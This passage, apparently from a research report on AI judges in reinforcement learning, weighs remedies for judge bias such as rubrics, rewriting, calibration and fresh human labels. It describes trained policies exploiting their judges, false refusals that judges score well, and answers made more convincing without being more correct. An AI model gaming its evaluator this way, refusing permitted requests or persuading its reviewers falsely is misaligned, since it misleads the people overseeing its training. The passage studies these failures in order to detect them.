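| Applying a correction estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

The warning made no useful difference, which is unsurprising because these judges can't recognise responses from related models. Other changes to the instructions also failed. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at the false refusals, but gpt-oss-120b still gave those refusals high scores. Rubrics made their smaller judges agree more with the stronger one but did not stop the policies from exploiting those judges. The stronger judge wrote the rubrics, so rubrics written by people might do better. The judge would still have to apply them, though, and safety judges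 have been slow to change their verdicts when the written definition changes.

Tests of rewriting gave conflicting results. Removing style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, but paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's error bias. The two tests used different judges, measures and rewriting methods. In harmlessness evaluations, a model that rephrases a dangerous answer might also leave out a step or add a warning, which would change the harm the judge is supposed to measure.

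Calibration with similar examples worked best, cutting the error bias by more than half, but 7.3 points remained. The overall correction failed, which shows that the bias differs between kinds of cases. A correction for harmlessness would therefore need examples that resemble the trained policy's responses. A correction estimated before training could miss a behavior that the policy learned later.

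### Fresh human labels after training

Of these remedies, only fresh human labels can expose an error shared by every available judge. Developers can use them without knowing how the judge and the feedback model are related, or which features the judge overrates. If the labels cover a random sample of responses from before and after training, researchers can also use them to correct the measured gain.

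Even a small sample can reveal a widespread exploit. If a new pattern appears in 5% of a policy's responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. People reviewing the sample should see complete responses and be free to describe anything odd, because reviewers who can only choose "harmful" or "harmless" would mark a false refusal as harmless. Finding a rare but severe failure requires a much larger sample or a targeted search.

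People can also be fooled. Wang cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. When the harm is technical, a few dozen labels from specialists could be more informative than several hundred from crowdworkers who, like the judge, are swayed by a reassuring tone.
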